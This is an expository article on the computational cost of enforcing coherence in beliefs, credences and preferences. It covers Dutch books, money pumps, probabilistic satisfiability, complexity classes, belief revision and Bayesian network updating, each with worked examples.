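# The computational cost of enforcing coherence and the cost of tolerating incoherence

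## What coherence requires and how computational cost is measured

Coherence is the fit among an agent's attitudes. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, is coherent when its beliefs are consistent with one another, its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, its preferences contain no cycles, and its choices maximize expected utility. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have long treated coherence as a mark of rationality, but checking for it or restoring it can take more computation than any real agent has. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, therefore has to weigh enforcement cost against tolerance loss. Enforcement cost is the amount of these resources it uses to find and remove incoherence. Tolerance loss is the accuracy or utility it can expect to lose by leaving incoherence in place.

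### The four requirements

An agent's belief set contains the propositions it believes outright, and the agent suspends judgment on all others. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who is 70% sure of rain has credence 0.7 in rain. A preference ranks one option above another.

Logical consistency requires that all of an agent's beliefs can be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) opens with someone who believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. Most people would notice that inconsistency at once. Others are harder to notice, because a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even when every smaller selection from it is consistent. Suppose an agent believes that the train is late, that if the train is late Ann misses the meeting, that if Ann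 misses the meeting the contract lapses, and that the contract does not lapse. Any three of these beliefs can be true together, but not all four.

Credences must obey the probability axioms. No credence is below 0, every tautology (a sentence true in all possible cases) has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The axiom about tautologies applies even to sentences whose status the agent has never worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth. If the sentence is a tautology, the axioms rule out a credence of 0.5, even though that credence seems sensible given what the agent knows.

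Preferences must be transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

Finally, the agent must choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. It assigns utility 7 to carrying an umbrella in either weather, 0 to getting soaked and 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 7, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

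The statistician Bruno de Finetti applied the word "coherent" only to credences. The physicists DeBrota and Love (2021), in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*, use it more broadly, for a single norm from which probabilities, utilities and expected utility maximization all follow. They acknowledge that someone may accept the norm but lack the time, money or computing power to meet it.

### Three arguments for coherence

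Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The agent then considers $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it does not. If the agent buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1, because exactly one bet pays out, so it loses ten cents whatever the weather. These bets form a Dutch book, which *Dutch Book Arguments* (Peterson, 2020) describes as a series of bets that each seem acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Credences that violate the probability axioms always permit a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved in 1955 that credences that obey the axioms do not, given suitable limits on the bets. The size of the sure loss is a natural starting point for measuring how incoherent an agent is.

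The loss may never happen, though. The agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both bets would give it a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books notes that if the incoherence depends on a complicated logical truth, a bookmaker may have to know that truth to exploit it, so exploiting the agent may also require computation.

A money pump exploits cyclic preferences to produce a sure loss, as a Dutch book does with incoherent credences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the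 candidate has the original contract again and has lost $60.

A candidate who foresaw these trades would stop partway. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers, in which the pump works because the candidate knows the offers in advance. The dean first offers to close the matter for $20 and let the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate declines, the dean offers a free swap to the associate post, and if the candidate declines that too, a free swap to the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the candidate would accept the last offer, so turning down the associate post means getting the assistant post, which is worse. The candidate would therefore accept the associate post if it were offered. But the full professorship less $20 is better than the associate post, so the candidate pays at the start to keep a contract that was free to keep.

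*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) argues for coherence on the basis of accuracy rather than money. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, penalizes each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a total penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate either way, with penalties of 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that every set of credences that violates the axioms has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world, a relation known as accuracy dominance. Later theorems extended the result to a wide family of accuracy measures and showed that no rival dominates a coherent set.

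The accuracy argument supports consistency in large sets of outright beliefs less strongly than it supports the probability axioms, even before counting computational cost. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets and one winner, and a true belief scores 1 and a false one −4. An agent that believes of every ticket that it will lose has nine true beliefs and one false one, so it is guaranteed a score of 5, while suspending judgment on all ten tickets scores 0. The ten beliefs score higher even though they cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic utility explains that dominance rules out inconsistency only in sets that are small relative to the penalty for error.

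### Detecting, repairing and preventing incoherence

All of these arguments compare an incoherent agent with a coherent one and ignore the work of getting from incoherence to coherence. That work takes different forms. Detection means finding out whether the agent's attitudes fit together. Repair means changing them so that they do, usually by as little as possible. Prevention means forming and updating attitudes so that they always fit together.

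Detecting, repairing and preventing incoherence are all trivial in the rain example. Detection takes one addition, since 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. Repair also requires a choice, because (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45) are all coherent; the last is the smallest change if one measures change by squared differences. The agent could prevent the problem by storing only its credence in rain and subtracting it from 1 to get the other.

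With more attitudes, detecting incoherence and making the smallest repair can take different amounts of computation. A method for making the smallest repair leaves a coherent set unchanged, so an agent can detect incoherence by running it and checking for changes. Smallest repair is therefore at least as hard as detection, apart from the work of comparing the sets before and after. An agent that can only detect inconsistency can still build a consistent belief set by going through its beliefs one at a time and keeping each that is consistent with those already kept. But this may not give the smallest repair, because the result depends on the order. Someone who believes "it is raining and cold", "it is not raining" and "it is not cold" loses two beliefs by starting with the first, but only one by starting with the last. Finding the repair that gives up the fewest beliefs may require searching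 through many selections.

Preventing incoherence takes memory and computation even when there is no incoherence to fix. One method that guarantees coherent credences is to store a weight for every combination of truth and falsehood across all the sentences the agent has opinions about, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent computes its credence in a sentence by summing the weights of the combinations where that sentence is true. When evidence comes in, it deletes the combinations the evidence excludes and rescales the rest. The number of weights grows from two for a single sentence, such as one about rain, to about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrelated sentences.

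### How cost grows with the size of the problem

Each new yes-or-no sentence doubles the number of combinations, so n sentences have 2ⁿ combinations. This is exponential growth. In polynomial growth, the number of steps is at most proportional to a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. The table compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that tests all 2ⁿ combinations, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second and tests one combination per step.

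| Sentences (n) | Steps at n³ | Combinations (2ⁿ) | Time to try every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 10³ | a microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 10⁹ | a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The n³ method finishes the last row in a thousandth of a second. With exhaustive search, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more sentences in the same time.

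For this reason, computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if some method solves it in polynomial time and intractable if none does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that this convention counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible and excludes some exponential methods that would run faster on every input likely to arise in practice.

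### Classes of problem

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes, and the kind of question a problem poses is a good guide to its class.

P is the set of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1, which Euclid's algorithm determines using a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits.

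NP contains questions of the form "is there one that works?", where anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The central example for coherence is satisfiability, or SAT, which is the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the basic sentences makes a given formula true. If the formula is a set of beliefs joined with "and", this is the question of whether the beliefs are consistent.

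NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. Every problem in NP can be translated quickly into any one of them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for everything in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, and researchers have since identified tens of thousands of others. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these but need not be in NP. Many problems that ask for the best solution, rather than any solution, are NP-hard.

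Problems in coNP are questions about whether something holds in every case, and a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Examples are whether a conclusion follows from a set of beliefs and whether the beliefs are inconsistent, meaning that every assignment of truth values makes at least one of them false.

The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems that require counting solutions. If an agent treats all combinations as equally likely, the probability of rain is the number of combinations with rain divided by the total number of combinations. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

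PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that a version of Go on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Planning in an unpredictable world has much the same form.

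These classes describe only problems that an algorithm can solve. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth.

### What a hardness result does and does not establish

Most proofs that a problem is intractable are conditional. They show that it has no polynomial-time method if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. The same assumption would make the hardest problems in coNP, #P and PSPACE intractable, because a fast method for any of them would yield one for SAT. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, largely because decades of work on thousands of equivalent problems have produced no fast method for any. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which the field had considered a warm-up for P≠NP since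 the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Computational Complexity advises against expecting AI to settle the main question soon. Widely held assumptions can still be false. In October 2026 an OpenAI algorithm, discussed in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P≠NP and was also widely held. That algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time.

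Hardness results also concern the worst case. A method's running time is usually measured by the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size, so one family of hard inputs is enough to make a problem intractable, even if every other input is easy. A search for an assignment that makes 50 beliefs true may succeed on its first try. If the beliefs fall into ten unrelated groups of five basic sentences each, the agent can check each group separately and try at most 320 combinations in all. The exhaustive search takes the full 10¹⁵ steps only when the beliefs are interconnected and no assignment, or almost none, satisfies them, and better methods avoid much of that work too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on complexity gives SAT as a standard example of an NP-complete problem that known methods solve in polynomial time on average or for many of the inputs that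 arise in practice. How much computation a particular agent needs depends on which inputs it meets, and an opponent who chooses those inputs can make it face hard ones often, even if they are otherwise rare.

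## Checking whether beliefs and probabilities are consistent

Checking whether a set of outright beliefs is consistent is the satisfiability problem (SAT). One can check consistency with a truth table, which lists every assignment of true and false. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the size of such tables to argue that ideal consistency is infeasible. The form of an agent's beliefs determines how much of this checking the agent can avoid.

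Computer scientists usually rewrite beliefs as clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a basic sentence or its negation. For example, "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" becomes "the train is not late, or Ann misses the meeting", which has two literals. When no clause has more than two, an agent can check consistency in polynomial time by following implications, because "p or q" means "if not p, then q" and "if not q, then p". The beliefs are inconsistent exactly when, for some basic sentence, chains of these implications lead from the sentence to its negation and back. This method doesn't work for clauses with three literals, because ruling out p in "p or q or r" still leaves a choice between q and r, and the choices multiply from clause to clause. SAT with three literals per clause is NP-complete.

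### Credences as a system of equations

A possible world is one of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n basic sentences. An agent's credences are coherent if the worlds can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1, so that the credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. An agent can prevent incoherence by storing such weights. Deciding whether they exist for a given set of credences is called probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. George Boole posed this problem in 1854, and others rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence in 1986 (Finger, 2019, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*).

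PSAT is a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities. It has one unknown for each world's probability, one equation for each sentence the agent has assessed, and one more equation requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". There are four worlds, because A and B can each be true or false.

| World | A | B | Weight |
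|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | w₁ |
| 2 | true | false | w₂ |
| 3 | false | true | w₃ |
| 4 | false | false | w₄ |

The equations are

- w₁ + w₂ = 0.7
- w₁ + w₃ = 0.6
- w₁ = 0.2
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

The first three give w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 0.4. The weights of worlds 1 to 3 then add to 1.1, so w₄ has to be −0.1. No weight may be negative, so the credences are incoherent.

The same program shows which credences in "A and B" would have been coherent. If the agent leaves w₁ open, then w₂ = 0.7 − w₁, w₃ = 0.6 − w₁ and w₄ = w₁ − 0.3. These are all nonnegative only if w₁ is between 0.3 and 0.6. For example, a credence of 0.4 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

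The failed solution shows how to construct a Dutch book. The equations imply w₄ = 1 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.2, and the signs of the last three terms show which bets the agent buys and which it sells. The agent buys a $1 bet on A for $0.70 and a $1 bet on B for $0.60, and sells a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.20, so it spends $1.10 overall. It gets back $1 if at least one of A and B is true and nothing otherwise, so it loses at least $0.10 in every world. De Finetti proved, as Finger sets out, that a Dutch book exists exactly when the linear program has no solution.

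### Why a few worlds are enough

Algorithms can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, but here the size grows exponentially with the number of basic sentences. PSAT is therefore not obviously in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) showed in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that an agent with coherent probabilities for m sentences can demonstrate their coherence with at most m + 1 worlds and their weights. The m assessed sentences make m + 1 equations. If a solution gives positive weight to more than m + 1 worlds, there are more positive weights than equations, so the agent can raise some of them and lower others without changing any of the sums. It can keep shifting weight this way until one weight reaches 0 and that world drops out, then repeat the step until at most m + 1 worlds remain.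 An agent that has assessed 100 sentences built from 50 basic ones therefore needs at most 101 worlds. The weights are fractions short enough to write down, and checking them takes only addition.

PSAT is also NP-hard, because when an agent gives credence 1 to every sentence on its list, checking those credences for consistency is the ordinary SAT problem. Both problems are therefore NP-complete, and *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) calls it surprising that adding probabilities does not move the problem into a harder class. The result holds even if the agent's opinions are comparisons or weighted sums, such as "rain is at least twice as likely as snow".

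Demonstrating incoherence is harder. A Dutch book is a short list of stakes, but verifying it requires showing that the agent loses in all 2ⁿ worlds.

### Hard for credences where it is easy for beliefs

Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that PSAT remains NP-complete when every clause has at most two literals, a restriction that makes SAT easy. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour.

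For each point in the network, let an agent have credence 1/3 that it is red, 1/3 that it is green and 1/3 that it is blue. Let the agent also be certain that no point has two colours and that no two linked points share a colour. None of these sentences needs more than two literals. If the credences are coherent, the three credences for each point add up to certainty that it has a colour, so every world with positive weight is a valid colouring. Conversely, given a valid colouring, the agent can change red to green, green to blue and blue to red to get a second, repeat the change to get a third, and give each a weight of 1/3. The credences are therefore coherent exactly when the network has a valid colouring. The credences of 1/3 are needed because the requirement that each point be red, green or blue cannot be expressed in clauses of two literals.

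The paper also shows that PSAT takes polynomial time when clauses have at most two literals and the network formed by linking basic sentences that appear in the same clause is a tree, with no loops. The proof covers a somewhat wider class of networks, those that can be drawn with no crossing lines and with every literal on the outer edge. The number of steps grows roughly as n⁶.

One way to solve PSAT is to look for a Dutch book instead of weights on the possible worlds. A choice of stakes guarantees a loss only if the agent loses even in its best world. Finding that world means finding the truth assignment whose true clauses have the greatest total stake, which is the weighted MAXSAT problem. Any method for MAXSAT on some class of clauses therefore yields a method for PSAT on the same class, with only polynomial extra work. However, MAXSAT is NP-hard even with two literals per clause.

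### De Finetti's coherence check

In PSAT, every clause can have its own credence. De Finetti separated the logical relations among sentences, which the agent takes as certain, from the agent's credences in the sentences themselves. The resulting check, called CPA (for "check of coherence of probability assessment"), is a special case of PSAT. It is still NP-complete in general, as Baioletti, Capotorti and colleagues (2000) note in *Elimination of Boolean variables for probabilistic coherence*.

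For some classes of problem, however, the check is much easier. *Probability logic and optimization SAT* (Pretolani, 2005) showed that for a class called ideal formulas, de Finetti's check takes time proportional to the length of the formula, while PSAT remains NP-complete. De Finetti's check is fast here because the agent can test each clause separately. If "p or q" is certain, the credences in p and q must add up to at least 1, and in an ideal formula, credences that pass every such test are coherent. In PSAT the clauses may be uncertain, so worlds where some of them are false remain possible, and the agent has to work out which clauses can be false together.

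Another paper called *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Finger and De Bona 2011) gives an example of how testing clauses separately can miss incoherence outside the ideal class. Three friends share a table at a bar, at least two of them are there every night, and each claims to go on only 60% of nights. For any two of the friends, at least one is certain to be there, and the credences that each is there add up to 1.2, so every clause passes its test. But the claims cannot all be true, because having at least two friends there every night requires the three percentages to add up to at least 200%, and they add up to 180%. The three clauses form a loop. Removing any one would leave an ideal formula, and credences of 0.6 would then be coherent.

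An agent can check consistency with less computation if it treats its general rules as certain and is uncertain only about particular facts, provided the rules have a suitable structure. However, it then cannot express doubt about a rule.

### Conditional credences

A conditional credence is a credence in one sentence on the supposition that another is true. If an agent has credence 0.9 that Ann misses the meeting given that the train is late, its credence that the train is late and Ann misses the meeting should be 0.9 times its credence that the train is late. This requirement adds one linear equation in the weights, so conditional credences fit into the same program. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that checking them for consistency is NP-complete as well.

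The program can miss incoherence when a condition has credence 0. Suppose an agent has credence 0 that a dart lands on the exact centre point of a board and, conditional on its landing there, credence 0.8 that it sticks and 0.5 that it does not. Both equations reduce to 0 = 0, so the program accepts these credences. They violate de Finetti's standard, which requires conditional credences to be coherent with one another even when their condition has credence 0.

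*Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) gives a procedure that catches such cases. The agent solves the system for all its credences, and if there is no solution, they are incoherent. If there is one, the agent takes the conditional credences whose conditions have weight 0 in every solution and checks them separately, using only worlds where at least one of those conditions holds. It repeats this until no such credences remain. In the dart example, every world in the second round has the dart at the centre, and the check fails because 0.8 and 0.5 add up to more than 1. Each round settles at least one credence, so there are never more rounds than credences. *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, by Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues, reduces the whole check to standard tasks in probabilistic logic, so the solution methods for PSAT also work here.

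The problem becomes harder when an agent compares one conditional credence with another, or regards two sentences as independent. Independence means that the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B, and a product of unknowns is not linear. Bläser and colleagues credit Mossé and others with showing that, once products are allowed, the check is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE. If any solution exists, so does one with few worlds, but its weights may need too many digits to write down in polynomial space.

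### Solving the program without writing it out

Since a few worlds suffice, a practical method called column generation looks for the right ones and ignores the rest. Its name comes from the linear program's table, where each world is a column. In the version Finger describes, the agent first separates the clauses it is certain of from its credences in basic sentences, introducing a new basic sentence for each compound one where necessary. It then ignores the clauses and picks and weights a few worlds to reproduce the credences, which is always possible. Some of these worlds break a clause, and the agent tries to move all the weight off them.

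Solving this small program also gives a dual value for each credence, which the agent can use to compute whether adding a given world would reduce the weight on forbidden worlds. The agent then uses a SAT solver, which searches for satisfying assignments, to look for a world that meets the clauses and would reduce this weight. If the solver finds one, the agent adds it and solves the small program again. If no such world exists and forbidden worlds still have weight, the credences are incoherent.

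For the three friends, the method can start with a weight of 0.6 on all three being present and 0.4 on an empty table. These weights match the friends' claims, but an empty table is impossible. The solver then supplies the three worlds in which exactly two friends are present, and weight shifts to them until each has 0.3 and the empty table has 0.1. The last 0.1 cannot move because every allowed world has at least two friends at the table, so the credences would have to add up to at least 2, and they add up to only 1.8.

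In the worst case, the method needs exponentially many rounds, and each round may require solving a hard SAT problem. The method works well when SAT solvers work well, as they do on many practical problems.

A more direct method is to write the check as an integer program. In *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming*, De Bona, Cozman and Finger (2015) fix the number of worlds in advance at the few that are needed, and treat both the weights of those worlds and the truth values in them as unknowns, with each truth value either 0 or 1. Each world's contribution to a credence is then the product of a truth value a and a weight p. To keep the program linear, they replace this product with a new unknown b and require 0 ≤ b ≤ a and a − 1 + p ≤ b ≤ p. These conditions make b equal to 0 when a is 0 and equal to p when a is 1.

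This approach can also handle opinions joined with "or". In one of the paper's examples, David is certain that exactly two of his friends Alice, Bob and Charlie will go to a particular bar tonight, and he gives them probabilities of 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7 of going there. He is incoherent, because these probabilities add up to 15/7 when they should add up to 2. Now suppose each probability is for the friend going to their favourite of two bars, and David does not say which bar that is. Then he can be coherent, but only if Charlie alone prefers the other bar. In that case Charlie's probability of going to the first bar is 3/7, and 6/7 + 5/7 + 3/7 = 2.

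Baioletti and colleagues tried a third approach, eliminating basic sentences one at a time with rules that resemble an early method for SAT. Each elimination shrinks the logical part of the problem but can add numerical constraints that the agent must then check.

### Where the hard cases lie

Experiments on random problems give some idea of how often the worst case occurs. For SAT with three literals per clause, difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to basic sentences. Almost every problem has a solution when the ratio is below about 3, and almost none does when it is above about 6. Solvers finish quickly in both ranges. Running times peak near 4.3, where about half the problems have a solution. Researchers call the shift from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable problems a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

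Finger and De Bona found the same pattern in PSAT. With 40 basic sentences and 4 credences, the transition came at a ratio of about 4. A faster method let them use 150 sentences and 12 credences, and the transition moved to about 3.9. They had expected a shift in this direction, since each added credence is another way for a problem to have no solution. An older linear-programming method took much longer on the first experiment's problems and showed no peak, so the peak depends partly on the algorithm. In the experiments with integer programming, De Bona and colleagues saw the easy-hard-easy pattern again, and incoherent problems took longer than coherent ones.

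Away from the peak, Finger and De Bona's solver took 0.76 seconds to confirm that 50 credences with 400 clauses over 400 basic sentences were coherent. It took 29.4 seconds to show that 100 credences with 800 clauses over 200 basic sentences were incoherent. Published results from around 1990 had covered problems with up to 140 basic sentences and 300 sentences with assigned probabilities.

According to *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), most problems fall in the easy regions, though nobody has a theoretical explanation for the peak in difficulty. This is only partly encouraging for a bounded agent, because the experiments drew clauses at random, and no real agent forms its beliefs that way. An agent that keeps adding opinions about the same subjects also raises its ratio of clauses to basic sentences, which may move it from the easy region towards the peak.

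### Structures that make checking cheap

Using the structure of an agent's opinions gives a firmer guarantee of consistency than random experiments do. Suppose an agent has opinions about 50 sentences arranged in a row, and each opinion concerns either one sentence or two neighbours. The agent can store four weights for each of the 49 neighbouring pairs, 196 in all, instead of 10¹⁵ weights for whole worlds. The weights for any two pairs that share a sentence must imply the same credence in that sentence. When the sentences form a row, pair weights that meet this condition can always be combined into a set of weights for whole worlds.

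When the pairs form a loop, probabilities that are consistent between pairs may not fit any joint distribution. For each pair of the three friends at the bar, the agent could assign 0.2 to both being present and 0.4 to each being there without the other. Every pair then gives each friend a 60% chance of being there, yet no distribution over all three friends fits. To catch the problem, the agent has to treat the three as one cluster with eight weights, one for each combination of who is present.

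Treewidth measures how large such clusters have to be. A tree has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and it rises as the sentences become more interconnected. The number of weights grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster but only in proportion to the number of clusters, so an agent with thousands of sentences in clusters of five can check them all.

Researchers have found more easy structures since 1988. *Easy Cases of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Andersen and Pretolani, 2001) solves PSAT for networks of treewidth 2 and shows how to extend the method to higher treewidths. It also gives a linear-time algorithm for clauses that form a directed network without cycles. *Optimization and probabilistic satisfiability on nested and co-nested formulas* (Pretolani, 2011) reduces the check for these two classes of formulas to a linear program whose size is proportional to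 the length of the formula.

Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) proved the broadest result in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. For yes-or-no sentences and any fixed treewidth, checking credences and weighted sums of them takes polynomial time, and the exponent does not rise with the treewidth. If the agent has opinions about quantities with many possible values, such as temperatures, the exponent does rise with the treewidth, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid this. The guarantee also does not cover opinions that multiply probabilities, so if an agent regards some of its sentences as independent, its opinions may be hard to check even when they form something close to a tree.

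## Restoring consistency after new evidence

An agent with consistent beliefs can become inconsistent by learning something new. The agent in the train example believes p (the train is late), "if p then q" (then Ann misses the meeting) and "if q then r" (then the contract lapses). If it learns not-r, it has to give up at least one of its beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which.

### Revising a set of beliefs

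In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and his colleagues developed a theory of how a rational agent revises its beliefs when it learns a new sentence. The agent should accept the sentence, stay consistent and give up as little as possible. Nebel (1994), in *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, lists eight postulates that make these requirements precise. One implies that an agent gives up no beliefs if the new sentence is consistent with what it already believes. Another requires logically equivalent sentences to lead to the same revision.

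The train example has three minimal repairs, because dropping any one of the three old beliefs is enough. With n independent conflicts of this kind there are 3ⁿ minimal repairs, since the choices in each conflict can be combined freely. Twenty such conflicts involve only 60 beliefs but have about 3.5 billion minimal repairs.

If the agent has no reason to prefer one repair over the others, it can believe only what follows from all of them. This rule also lets it answer questions without repairing anything. In the train example, it would still believe that if Ann missed the meeting, the train was late, because that follows from each of the three repairs.

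Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that this cautious form of revision is harder than checking consistency. Deciding whether a sentence follows from every repair is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP make up the first level. To show that a sentence does not survive the revision, the agent has to find a repair that does not imply it. For each selection of beliefs it considers, the agent must check that the selection is consistent with the new sentence and that putting back any dropped belief would make it inconsistent. Each of these checks is a SAT problem. An agent that could solve any SAT problem in one step could quickly find some repair by adding beliefs one at a time, but it might still have to search exponentially many repairs to find one that does not imply the sentence.

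Restricting beliefs to a simpler form helps only to a limited extent. A Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation, as in "if p and q, then r", and checking a set of Horn clauses for consistency takes linear time. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* describes Eiter and Gottlob's one positive result, which is that several methods of revision take polynomial time if all the beliefs are Horn clauses and the new sentence is short. However, the revised beliefs may not be Horn clauses, so the next revision may be hard. For example, an agent that believes p and q and learns that they are not both true ends up believing "p or q", which has two literals without a negation.

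### Cheaper ways to revise

Much of the computation comes from considering every repair. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* shows that the problem drops to a lower level of the polynomial hierarchy if the agent settles on one repair. The result is also no longer than the old beliefs and the new sentence together. Nebel reports that if the agent instead keeps what all the repairs have in common, the result cannot in general be written compactly unless the hierarchy collapses to a few levels, which most researchers doubt.

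An agent can choose a repair by ranking its beliefs in advance. Suppose it ranks "if q then r" highest, because that is a term of the contract, followed by "if p then q", then p, and finally an unrelated belief that the office is closed on Friday. Nebel compares two ways of using such a ranking.

In cut revision, the agent keeps the longest stretch from the top of the ranking that is consistent with the new sentence, and drops everything below it. Here it keeps the two conditionals and drops p. It also drops the belief about Friday, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The agent can find the cut by repeatedly halving the range where it might lie, so a ranking with 1,000 levels needs about ten consistency checks.

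Linear revision goes down the ranking and keeps each level that is consistent with the levels kept so far. The agent loses p but keeps the belief about Friday. This requires one check per level, or about 1,000 checks instead of ten. Both methods satisfy all eight postulates, whereas the cautious method, applied to a ranked list of beliefs, can violate some of them.

Nebel also considers keeping only the beliefs that appear in every repair, a method known as "when in doubt, throw it out". In the unranked train example, the agent would lose all three old beliefs. The result is short but no easier to compute, because the agent still has to know what every repair contains.

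A long series of revisions is not much harder to compute than a single one. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a polynomial number of SAT checks is enough to work out what an agent believes after a sequence that mixes many kinds of revision.

Truth maintenance systems reduce the work of restoring consistency by recording the reasons for each belief. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, a program records which beliefs it used to derive each new one. When it derives a contradiction, it traces these records back to the assumptions responsible, withdraws one, and withdraws every conclusion that no longer has support. Tracing the records takes little computation, but the program detects only contradictions that its own inferences have reached. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores every minimal set of assumptions that supports each conclusion. The program can then switch from one repair to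 another without repeating its inferences, but the number of sets to store can grow exponentially.

### Updating credences

A Bayesian agent does not have to choose among repairs. If its credences were coherent before and it gave the evidence a credence above 0, it can delete the worlds that the evidence rules out and rescale its credences in the rest. This gives exactly one new set of credences, which is also coherent, but it is difficult to compute when there are many worlds.

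A Bayesian network stores the weights of all these worlds in compressed form. It has one node for each basic sentence, and arrows between some of the nodes that never form a cycle. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its sentence for every combination of its parents' truth values. The probability of a world is the product of one entry from each table.

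In the train example, the arrows run from "the train is late" to "Ann misses the meeting" to "the contract lapses". Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the train is late. Its credence that Ann misses the meeting is 0.9 if the train is late and 0.1 if it is not, and its credence that the contract lapses is 0.9 if she misses the meeting and 0.1 if she does not. The world where all three sentences are true then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. When the agent learns that the contract has not lapsed, its credence that the train is late falls from 0.9 to 0.66, and its credence that Ann missed the meeting falls from 0.82 to 0.34. The agent becomes less sure of all three links instead of dropping one. Storing this network takes five numbers, and a chain of 50 sentences takes 99 instead of 10¹⁵.

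Updating a Bayesian network can be hard even when the network is stored compactly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a SAT problem. Each basic sentence becomes a node with no parents and a probability of 0.5. Further nodes compute whether each clause is true, and a last node is true when all the clauses are. The last node has a probability above 0 exactly when the clauses are consistent.

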